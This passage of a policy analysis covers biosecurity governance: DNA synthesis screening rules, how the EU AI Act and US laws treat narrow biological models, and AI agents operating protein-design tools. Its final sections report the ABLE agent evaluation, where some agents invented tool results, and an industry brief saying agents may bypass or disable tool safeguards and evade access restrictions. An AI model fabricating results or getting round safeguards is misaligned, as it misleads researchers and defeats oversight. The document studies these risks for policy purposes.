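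The repair did not solve the underlying problem that most screening looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. Teran reports proposals to screen for a protein's likely function instead, which goes further than Sandbrink's suggestion of comparing predicted shapes. But function is harder to predict than shape, and a program that raised too many false alarms would slow down honest customers.

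In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports DNA security projects, write that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new methods of assembling DNA. They also warn that many screening procedures may need repairs because of what AI agents can now do. They remain optimistic about better screening, but say they would give it lower priority if it became less reliable than they had hoped.

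### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The policy replaced a 2024 framework that already required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) from companies that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The main change is that the government will now test whether the screening works.

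NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy requires anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The software's operators will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

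It also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Biologists cautiously welcomed the policy in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but objected that it leaves shorter sequences unchecked and covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that laboratories already own many benchtop machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange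 them.

The gap in coverage is the most serious of these problems. A private laboratory can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing, which saves money by not checking. In Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied only to suppliers that screen, meeting both targets at their minimum would still leave about 28 in every 100 suppliers that might fill a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). The plan therefore also relies on buyers not knowing which suppliers those are. Reporting to the FBI helps, because a person refused by one company can't safely keep trying others.

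### A law for every supplier

Congress could close the American gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, known as S.3741, on 29 January. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, whoever pays for the research. The main provisions are:

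- Suppliers would have to screen orders and verify customers. They would also be able to share information, without revealing private details, to find dangerous sequences that someone had divided among several companies.
- The government would keep a list of dangerous sequences, with a fast procedure for adding new ones.
- Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, including with simulated attempts to get past the checks.
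- Courts could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.
- Established institutions such as universities could get faster review, and plainly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks.

Teran reports criticism that the bill could miss new AI designs because it relies on resemblance to known threats. The criticism is only partly fair. Suppliers would screen against a list, but the bill also requires NIST to develop models that predict a sequence's function, and the Secretary to review the rules at least every two years. A law that prescribed one screening method in detail would probably go out of date sooner.

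The bill has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. AI companies give up little by supporting a rule whose costs fall on another industry. Leaders of American DNA companies also signed, which is more telling because their companies would have to pay for the checks. But a law would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping safeguards.

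Even so, the Senate bill and a House bill, H.R. 10197, were still pending in mid-November 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next two-year term, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Europe, Britain and China

European plans are also incomplete. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it becomes law. Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines both alongside a similar effort in New Zealand.

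Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. The November policy gives them some incentive to comply, but a supplier that doesn't need federally funded customers can ignore it. S.3741 would give them more, since it covers sales to any American buyer. Neither would affect a foreign company that sells only outside the United States.

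China matters most for DNA synthesis screening because it has about 34% of the world's providers, by ChinaTalk's count. ChinaTalk recommends that the US and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. Screening would be a sensible place to start, since neither side would have to slow its AI industry and a test order can show whether a supplier screens.

### Which risks each control reaches

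Data restrictions and DNA screening would stop different things, and some dangers escape both.

| Danger | Restrictions on new pathogen data | DNA synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|
| A future model that learns dangerous traits from new virus experiments | Could prevent it or keep it in a secure environment | Works only when a user tries to make the design |
| A risky model that people have already downloaded | No effect on its present abilities | Can catch orders based on its designs |
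| A protein toxin | Outside the proposed levels, which cover viruses | Can catch the order if the software recognises the threat |
| A nerve agent or other chemical weapon | No effect | No effect, because nobody makes these from DNA |
| A natural pathogen that someone obtains or alters without ordering DNA | Little effect | No effect |
| A state weapons programme | Little effect, because a state can run its own experiments | Little effect, because a state can make its own DNA |

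The toxin row matters because toxins were what AI tools could design best in early 2025, according to the National Academies. The data levels would do nothing about them. Screening might help, but it would depend on software recognising redesigned proteins, and the Microsoft-led team found that software to be weak at this. To deter states, Guerra puts more hope in detecting an attack early and identifying who carried it out, since a government that expects to be caught may decide not to attack.

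Controls on data and DNA synthesis do not help decide who should benefit from AlphaFold or whether its predictions are right. They would not give access to a drug company shut out of AlphaFold 3, or correct a chemist's wrong structure.

Governments should first make screening compulsory for all DNA suppliers, because it guards against misuse of models that nobody can recall, as well as threats that need no AI. Suppliers already know how to screen, and many are asking for the law. Data restrictions need more testing, but for a few kinds of experiment governments can't wait for complete evidence, because a published dataset is as hard to recall as a model. Funders could begin with projects that measure what makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous, and decide who may see the results before paying for the work.

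## Which laws apply to narrow scientific systems?

No law in the European Union, the United States or Britain requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model like AlphaFold. The EU's AI law has rules for models, but they apply only to general-purpose ones. The US government had a reporting rule for biological models from 2023 to January 2025, and Britain has no statute on advanced AI models. Older laws on pathogens, exports and weapons still apply, because they regulate what people do, whatever software they use.

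### How the EU defines a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies and other bodies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the European market. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The Act doesn't define generality, so a developer can't tell from the text whether a model that performs many tasks within one science counts as general-purpose.

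In July 2025, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, offered a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data.

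*EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the draft guidelines set the threshold ten times lower. The Commission explains that its earlier examples included several models below 10^23, but that non-commercial groups had trained these purely for research. It decided such models were not typical of what the Act should cover.

The language requirement matters more for science. The Commission's reason is that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities.

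The test is only a guide, with exceptions in both directions. A text-generating model trained with 10^24 operations isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

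One of the Commission's examples is a model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems, again with 10^24 operations. It falls outside the definition because it can't generate language or pictures and does only a narrow set of tasks. None of the examples is a biological model.

### Four models under the test

The table applies the Commission's test to four kinds of model. The weather model is the one in the Commission's example.

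| | AlphaFold 3 | ESM3, largest version | Weather model | Leading chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.38 × 10^23 | About 10^24 | 10^24 | More than 10^25 |
| Above 10^23? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generates language? | No, it returns shapes | Only if protein sequences count | No | Yes |
| Does a wide range of tasks? | No | Only within protein science | No | Yes |
| General-purpose model? | No | Probably not | No | Yes |

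All four exceed the compute threshold, but only the chatbot is covered, because of what it produces and how many things it can do.

Qureshi and colleagues give a compute figure for the smallest ESM3 that probably belongs to the largest, so the table lists it for the largest. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) supports this by giving about 10^24 for the largest version.

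One of the Commission's own reference examples makes the mistake easier to see. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the example, a language model with 3.8 billion weights that was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10^22 operations. That model is almost three times the size of the smallest ESM3 and was trained on over four times as many tokens. The small ESM3 could hardly have needed 14 times as much compute, as the mistaken figure would imply.

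Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the small version because anyone can download it and run it without supervision. It is probably below the compute threshold, in which case it fails the Commission's test on compute as well as on language. If the Commission decided that protein sequences are a language, the test would cover the largest ESM3, which is already behind an API with safety filters, but not the version on people's own computers. That exclusion is less worrying because the developer removed viral proteins from the small version's training data, but the distinction would still be odd.

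### When a research model reaches the market

The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model without taking on a provider's duties.

A public download or an API can be enough to end the exclusion, because a model reaches the market, according to Freshfields, when somebody first makes it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Hopkins says the Act's research exemptions cover only models developed solely for science, which in her view leaves out the largest ESM3 and will leave out many future biological models. A university group that publishes a model for other researchers would have a good claim to an exemption. DeepMind's claim for AlphaFold 3 would be weaker, because Isomorphic was using the model on its drug projects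 from launch day.

The Act can apply to a model even if its owner keeps it secret. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if its owner uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Isomorphic uses IsoDDE to design drugs with its partners, which might well count where the partner is in the EU. If IsoDDE were a general-purpose model, the Commission could then ask for technical documents that no outside scientist has seen, but IsoDDE is too narrow for this duty to apply.

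### Why a narrow model can't be a "systemic risk"

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A general-purpose model can enter this group in two ways. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs there, though the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller one if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, such as the number of weights, the training data and results on benchmarks. It also includes the type of input a model takes, and gives biological sequences as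 an example.

Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the lawmakers had biological risks in mind. They also point to the Commission's code of practice, which makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks central to what providers must assess. Yet only a general-purpose model can receive the designation. If officials learned that a narrow model could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, they could not use these powers against it.

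The annex's mention of biological sequences shows that lawmakers cared about biology, but not that they meant to include models that do nothing else. A model might both read DNA and hold a conversation, and the annex would be relevant to it without any change to the rule about generality. Halstead expected developers to combine language models with biological tools in this way, and thought that the Act would cover the result.

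The Act's separate category of "high-risk" systems doesn't help much either. Whether a system qualifies depends largely on a list of intended uses, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets credit. Halstead thought biological AI tools were unlikely to qualify, because developers don't intend them for weapons and weapons aren't on the list. He also noted that the Commission can't add a new area of risk to the list by itself.

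### Ways to bring ESM3 in

Hopkins proposes two readings of the guidelines that would cover the largest biological models without any change to the Act.

One option is to treat protein and DNA sequences as language. The idea has some basis, since the guidelines never specify human language and they count computer code as text. But it fits badly with the Commission's reason for choosing language. ESM3 stores a great deal of knowledge about proteins but can't explain any of it to a person. Qureshi and colleagues, who would like ESM3 to be covered, concede that the guidelines leave little room for languages other than human ones.

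The other reading relies on the exception for models that fail the test but are unusually general. This is the better argument, given how many protein tasks ESM3 can do. It also has support in one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain lawmakers' aims. Under that recital, models should count as general if they have at least a billion weights and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means learning to fill in missing parts of the data. ESM3 was trained this way, and even its small version has more than a billion weights. However, the next recital gives text, audio, images and video as its examples of flexible output, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

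Hopkins would go further and count some narrower tools as general because one can use another's output. For example, one model might design a viral genome and another might predict how virulent the virus would be. The danger is real, but whether other models can use a tool's output is a poor test of generality. Models of floods or electricity demand can also use weather forecasts, yet the Commission has said that a weather model does not count as general.

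Qureshi and colleagues set out four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly, declare ESM3 a general-purpose model, and then designate it as a systemic risk.
- It could rewrite the guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by including models that do many tasks within one specialised field.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model with dangerous capabilities whether or not it is general-purpose.
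- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term step and would like new guidelines to go with it. The Commission could do both without waiting for new legislation. But to designate ESM3, it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and there is no common scale for comparing a protein model with a chatbot.

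A broader reading of "general-purpose" would also miss some potentially risky biological tools, which, as Halstead pointed out, don't perform a wide range of tasks even within biology. Only an amendment would cover those. It would take years, but it is the only one of the three changes to the AI Act that addresses danger directly, without first requiring a model to be broad.

None of the three would do much to regulate people who alter a finished model. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. The person who trained Evo on the viruses its developers had left out would probably have had no duties under the Act, even if Evo itself had been covered.

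### The case against covering everything

Most biological AI tools are harmless, and universities build most of them. A rule that treated every protein model as a potential systemic risk would take up researchers' time and money and prevent very little misuse. Some researchers would respond by not releasing their models, which would make their results harder to check.

Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strict rules and that academic work would keep its exemption. Hopkins is right that few models would be affected, because a threshold of 10^23 operations would exclude the vast majority of biological tools. But it would also exclude small specialised tools, which may be more dangerous. The proposal relies mainly on compute, which spares most scientists, rather than on what the tools do, which would identify the risky ones.

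The duties are also a poor fit for biological models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These rules make sense for a chatbot trained on newspapers and novels, but they would achieve little for AlphaFold 3, whose makers used public scientific data and have already described it. The strict tier fits even less well, because it requires the kind of adversarial testing that is dangerous to do on a design tool.

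Providers of free and open-source models can skip the technical documents and need not appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model is a systemic risk. According to Freshfields, a model qualifies for these exemptions only if its licence lets people use it for any purpose, change it and pass it on. This excludes licences limited to non-commercial use, so AlphaFold 3's weights wouldn't qualify even if the Act covered the model.

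This condition could also discourage careful release. Developers may check who their users are and forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety. But a developer who adopted managed access would normally also forbid users to share the weights, and would apparently lose the exemption by doing so. That would only mean more paperwork, but developers who took less care would avoid it. If the EU extends the Act to biological models, it should let developers restrict redistribution for safety reasons without losing the exemption.

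An extension would also not take effect quickly for existing models. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 both came out in 2024.

### The American threshold for biological models

The United States tried a different approach in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained "primarily on biological sequence data". It could therefore cover narrow biological models as well as general-purpose ones.

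The order required developers to describe their plans and how they were managing risks, including any tests for dangerous capabilities and any protection against theft. It didn't require them to assess the risks if they hadn't already done so, and the government couldn't use it to stop a release.

The rule applied to very few models. Halstead wrote in 2024 that it might cover only one existing model, although the appendix to his essay names three that appeared to exceed the threshold: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Galactica is a doubtful case because it is a language model that Meta trained largely on scientific papers rather than biological sequences.

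AlphaFold 3 isn't on Halstead's list, though its compute was above 10^23, and the wording of the order may explain why. AlphaFold 3 learned from sequences, but its main training data were molecular structures, which a lawyer could argue are not sequence data. RFdiffusion's compute was far below the threshold. The order might therefore not have covered either the best-known predictor or a leading design tool.

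President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It had been in force for less than 15 months, too short a time to learn whether the reports would have been useful. The order was right to create a separate category for biology, which the EU still lacks. Its weakness was using compute to decide which biological models belonged in that category.

### State laws

American states have since passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. To be covered, a model must also be trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law's main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

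No biological model described so far comes close to the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The largest ESM3 used about a hundredth of that. If the compute used to train protein language models kept growing 3.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, one would reach the threshold around the end of 2027. A structure predictor starting from AlphaFold 3's compute and growing 2.2-fold a year would take more than eight years. Even then, a model that worked only on proteins would probably not meet the generality requirement.

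Google easily meets SB 53's revenue condition, and it develops chatbots large enough for the law to cover. But the law's duties concern those large models, so Google doesn't have to include AlphaFold in its safety plan. SB 53 wouldn't cover a small company with a dangerous design tool, because neither the company's revenue nor its model would be large enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It did not require them to be general-purpose, so in principle it could have covered an enormous narrow model. In practice, biological models cost far too little to qualify. Even xTrimoPGLM-100B cost only about $1 million to train. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

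The compute threshold, any requirement that the model be general, and any minimum size for the developer also determine whether another state measure, such as Illinois' SB 315, could cover a narrow model. A state that wanted to cover biological design tools would have to drop the generality requirement and choose some measure other than compute, because lowering the compute threshold alone would mostly bring in more chatbots.

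### The Genesis Mission

The federal government now has more influence over scientific AI as an owner than as a regulator. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal datasets, the national laboratories' supercomputers and AI models for science on one platform.

The order requires the department to vet people who want to use the platform. The "uniform and stringent" controls that Teran described also come from the order. They cover data, models and computers, and outside collaborators must follow the rules on classified information, privacy and exports.

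This is a form of managed access with the government as host, much as Rivera recommended for high-risk tools. It applies only to people who use the platform. A company that trains a model on its own computers with public data has no duties under the order, and neither does a scientist who downloads that model. The order also has no scale of biological risk like NTI's, so the department would have to develop one to make a weather model easier to obtain than a model of virus mutations.

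### Britain's new laboratory

Britain has no statute on frontier AI, and nothing in British law requires the developer of a biological AI tool to report it or test it for misuse. Instead, the government has created organisations to study and use the technology. The AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models, and by 2024 it was supporting some work on biological tools.

In October 2026 the government added a second body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit organisation with £100 million of public money. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

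AI companies are contributing up to £200 million more, in services instead of cash. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing, credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant ones. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biological models. Google DeepMind will work with the laboratory on research and "will look to provide" access to its Gemini and specialised science models, which is an intention rather than a promise.

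The announcement gives the laboratory no power to inspect a model, set conditions on its release or demand information from a developer. The laboratory will advise the medicines regulator on AI-designed drugs, but its main job is to use AI for defence. Its staff may learn a lot about what the companies' models can do, but they will also depend on those companies for much of their equipment. The laboratory would therefore be poorly placed to act as a regulator later.

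*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) contrasts this strategy with the EU's heavy regulation and describes Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker". It also reports another 120 million for the AI Security Institute (printed in euros, though the government's figures are in pounds). The institute is better suited to independently testing risky biological tools, since evaluation is already its job. But without a law, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

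### Rules for laboratories

A researcher who modifies a virus in a way an AI tool proposed has to follow the same laboratory rules as one who thought of the change unaided. In the United States, anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, whoever funds the work. In Britain, a laboratory must assess the risks before it genetically modifies a microorganism, and must notify the Health and Safety Executive of the riskier projects.

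These rules have an advantage over compute thresholds because they cover the organism, whether its design came from ESM3, a small university model or a person. But many of the rules depend on lists of known pathogens, so an unfamiliar design could fall outside them. They also apply only once laboratory work begins, so they don't cover somebody who trains a model on virus data, publishes its weights and leaves the experiments to others.

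American officials tried to address this in a 2024 policy on dual-use research. The policy required extra review of certain federally funded experiments on pathogens. For work done only on computers, it encouraged but didn't require institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. A replacement could require this oversight as a condition of federal grants for the few projects that train models on dangerous pathogen traits. The requirement would then apply to university developers before they publish.

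### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The EU's dual-use regulation covers some biotechnology equipment, but Qureshi and colleagues note that it doesn't list biological AI software or model weights. They suggest adding biological foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks in biology, because the AI Act regulates the European market and not exports from it.

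Listing them would help with models that a company keeps on its own servers or sells to selected customers. It would do little about open models, which people in any country can download, because export controls generally exempt software that is already in the public domain. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that export controls also do nothing about misuse inside the EU.

One provision of the regulation can already apply to unlisted software. An exporter needs permission if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that an item may be intended for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A European company that knowingly sold a private protein-design model to a foreign weapons programme could therefore break the law. The provision depends on the exporter or the authorities knowing the buyer's purpose, which a competent weapons programme would try to hide.

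### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers toxins designed by AI as well as those taken from plants. Nerve agents like those in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment come under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a similar ban.

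The Biological Weapons Convention restricts biological agents according to their purpose, so it doesn't go out of date when the tools change. For the same reason, it places few limits on releasing a tool. Developing AlphaFold to study disease is plainly peaceful, and so is developing a model that predicts how a virus might escape a vaccine, even if someone else later misuses it.

The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, which must prohibit biological weapons within their own territory. Britain did so in the Biological Weapons Act 1974, and American law makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon. A person who used a design tool for that purpose could go to prison in either country. Prosecutors would have to prove the person's intent, which is difficult when the only evidence is a set of protein sequences that a vaccine researcher might also want.

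Enforcement against states is weaker still. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organisation that inspects factories, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years. Inspectors would find a modern programme's software even harder to interpret than its laboratories, because a state could use the same protein models and computers for both medicine and weapons.

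## What changes when a general-purpose model operates the narrow tool?

Most of these laws treat a chatbot and a protein model as separate products, but biologists increasingly use them together. An AI agent is a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it do things such as search databases, write code and run other programs. It can operate AlphaFold or a design tool for someone who has never learned to use such software.

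Halstead argues that beginners are unlikely to succeed with biological AI tools. This argument is weaker when a general-purpose model operates the tool, because the model can do the programming for them and supply some of the scientific knowledge they lack.

### How an agent runs a tool

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes agents from prediction programs such as AlphaFold. A person gives AlphaFold a defined problem in a fixed format and gets an answer. An agent starts with a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, chooses and runs tools, checks the results, and changes its plan if something goes wrong.

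Suppose a chemist asks an agent whether a mutation in a tumour protein could explain why a cancer drug has stopped working. The agent might proceed like this:

1. It interprets the question as a comparison between how the drug fits the normal protein and how it fits the mutated one.
2. It finds both sequences, picks AlphaFold 3 because that version can model small molecules, writes the input files and runs the program.
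3. It reads the predicted structures and their confidence scores.
4. If confidence is low around the drug, it looks for an experimental structure or tries another program.
5. It reports an answer and suggests a laboratory test.

The chemist no longer needs to know which program to use, how to format the input or what the scores mean. She still has to judge the answer, which can be difficult. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts that a molecule still sits in a binding pocket that mutations have destroyed, so an agent that accepted the prediction without checking it might wrongly tell her that the mutations make no difference.

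### What the ABLE benchmark found

The best public test of agents with biological AI tools comes from SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates AI models for biological risks. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) asked 15 general-purpose models to redesign a protein from a virus that infects people, in a way that could make the virus more harmful. All the work took place on computers. The team did not publish the virus's name, the property to be changed or the scoring details.

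ABLE has one planning task and eight tasks for carrying out the plan. The eight include finding the protein's structure, deciding which parts to change, choosing and running a design tool, and picking the best designs from AlphaFold 3's predictions. Each model tried each task ten times and received a score from 0 to 1.

Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every task. Of the other eight, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best. Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 researchers with experience in protein design or related fields, who could search the web but not use AI assistants. The table shows the average scores.

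| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The experts' planning score probably understates their ability. They had one hour, and a language model graded the plans for completeness, so an expert who left out an obvious step would lose marks. Their scores on running the design tool are more informative. Experts who met the team's preferred qualifications, such as hands-on experience with tools of this kind, averaged 0.94, compared with 0.72 for the rest. Familiarity with the software, which an agent can provide, seems to matter a lot, though 11 people is a small sample.

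The models did worst on the steps where they had to apply biological knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro chose suitable tools every time, but got a perfect score in only three of ten attempts at identifying which parts of the protein must not change, and three of ten at deciding what to change. It was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight steps. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for each step. For Gemini 3 Pro this gives 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6), since it never failed the other four steps.

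Models that anyone can download did worse on most tasks, partly because two of them, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before doing any work. When these two kept going, they scored 0.96 and 0.97 on running the design tool, above the experts' average. A user whose agent stops early can start it again, so the averages make these models look less useful than they are.

Some models also invented results instead of running the tool. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro never did this, but it would be a serious problem for a biologist who trusted another agent's report without checking that the tool had run.

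### What a computer-only test leaves out

ABLE made the work easier than it would be in a real project by installing the biological AI tools in advance, dividing the project into steps and, where needed, supplying the right answers from earlier steps. An agent working alone would have to set up the software and could spend hours building on an early mistake.

In other ways the test was harder than real use. Agents had one chance to submit each answer, whereas a real user could ask for corrections and try again. All 15 models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

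As a sensible precaution, nobody made the redesigned proteins, so the scores show only whether an agent can use the tools, not whether its designs would work. ABLE also did not measure uplift, because the people and the models worked separately. Cai and colleagues recommend giving people of different skill levels the same tasks with and without an agent. Even that would not show whether beginners could do the laboratory work. Teran reports mixed results from early studies of whether language models help non-experts in a laboratory.

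ABLE is therefore good evidence that agents reduce the computer skills needed for protein design, but it provides much less evidence about the practical skills needed to make anything.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

Agents can also direct laboratory equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a general-purpose model, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. Robots there carry out experiments that users specify over the internet.

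GPT-5 designed experiments intended to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery taken from cells instead of with living cells. It proposed mixtures of ingredients, and robots combined and incubated them, measured the protein by its fluorescence and sent back the data. GPT-5 then used the data to choose the next mixtures. The system ran 36,000 experiments over six months with "minimal human intervention", according to R&D World.

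The ingredients for a gram of the test protein cost $422, compared with an earlier best of $698, according to SynBioBeta. That is a fall of about 40%, not counting the robots or the staff. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports 27% more protein per litre.

People still chose the goal and the test protein, built the laboratory and its connection to GPT-5, and set up automatic checks that each experiment was properly specified. Such checks can stop a robot from receiving incomplete instructions, but they don't establish whether an experiment is safe or what it is for.

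The task suited automation well because the product was a fluorescent protein that researchers often use for tests, and each result was a number the system could try to improve. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. Experts told Teran that cloud laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does. The experiment shows that a general-purpose model can improve a well-defined process, but developing a drug or a pathogen involves much more varied work.

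### The risks that AI companies describe

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies that develop the most advanced AI, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* in July 2026. The brief argues that agents could help beginners use existing tools and help experts do more harm, for example by coordinating several tools in one project. Testing the agent and the tools separately could miss what they can do together.

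The brief also warns that agents could help people get around restrictions on biological AI tools. An agent might use published papers and open software to build a rough copy of a restricted tool, or help fine-tune a public model to restore an ability its developer had removed. Agents that write good code could therefore shorten the delay that managed access creates, though they could not supply unpublished experimental data.

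Safeguards inside a biological AI tool are unlikely to be enough. The brief cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them, and it recommends controls on the agent, the tool and the computer systems that connect them, with human review for riskier work. Monitoring also has to change, because an agent's project may involve dozens of steps that look harmless separately. A company can check a chatbot's conversation one question at a time, but it needs to examine the whole sequence of programs, files and data that an agent used.

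The brief calls its findings preliminary. Most of them concern what agents may be able to do, and the brief does not estimate how likely an attack is. It is still useful because the companies that make the agents are acknowledging risks in their own products.

### How OpenAI controls access to GPT-Rosalind

AI companies increasingly offer less restricted models to scientists who can show who they are and what they are doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

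OpenAI's version is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology and drug development. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for approved companies in the United States, with Amgen and Moderna among the first customers. In September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. The Discovery level covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. The Research level is for more advanced biology and requires a further review. Approved organisations may use the models only for internal work and may not offer them to outsiders in their own products.

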